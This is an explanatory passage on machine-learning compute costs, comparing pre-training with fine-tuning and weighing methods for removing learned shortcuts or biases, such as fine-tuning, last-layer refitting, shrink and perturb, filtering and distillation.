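In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, each pre-training run took roughly 460 times as many GPU-hours as a later fine-tuning run. Pre-training took about 15,600 GPU-hours, or five days on 128 GPUs, while fine-tuning took about 34, or 17 hours on two GPUs. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of run used slightly different GPU models. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation for pre-training.

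The cost of pre-training rises quickly with size. A common estimate is

computation ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

so a model with ten times as many weights, trained on ten times as much text, needs about 100 times the computation. Distillation at 60% to 80% of the cost of retraining would still be far more expensive than fine-tuning.

### Choosing between repair and retraining

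If the network already exists and the developer can obtain counterexamples, it makes sense to try fine-tuning first. By O'Brien and colleagues' figures, an attempt uses about 0.2% of the computation needed for retraining, so it is worthwhile even if it often fails. Refitting the last layer on balanced data is a preliminary test that takes even less computation. If it works, the network already has the features it needs. If both refitting and fine-tuning the whole network at higher learning rates fail, the network may never have learned the core feature properly, and the case for retraining is stronger.

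Starting again also makes more sense when the network is small or the new dataset is large, because pre-training then helps less. Shrink and perturb is a reasonable first choice in these cases, as long as the shortcut doesn't improve performance on the new data. With only a few hundred pictures, discarding the old weights would usually reduce accuracy too much.

Some developers need the old behaviour not to return during further training, for example because other people will fine-tune the model after release. For them, filtering or distillation has an advantage over ordinary fine-tuning, which often leaves the old ability easy to recover. If a shortcut merely causes mistakes in a finished product, that protection may not be worth the extra work.

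The best time to change pre-training data is when a developer is about to train a new model anyway, because the change can then add little computation and tests of the previous model can show which shortcuts to look for. The developer would still have to check the fine-tuning data, since a model with no pre-training learned the same bias from the biographies in Steed and colleagues' study.
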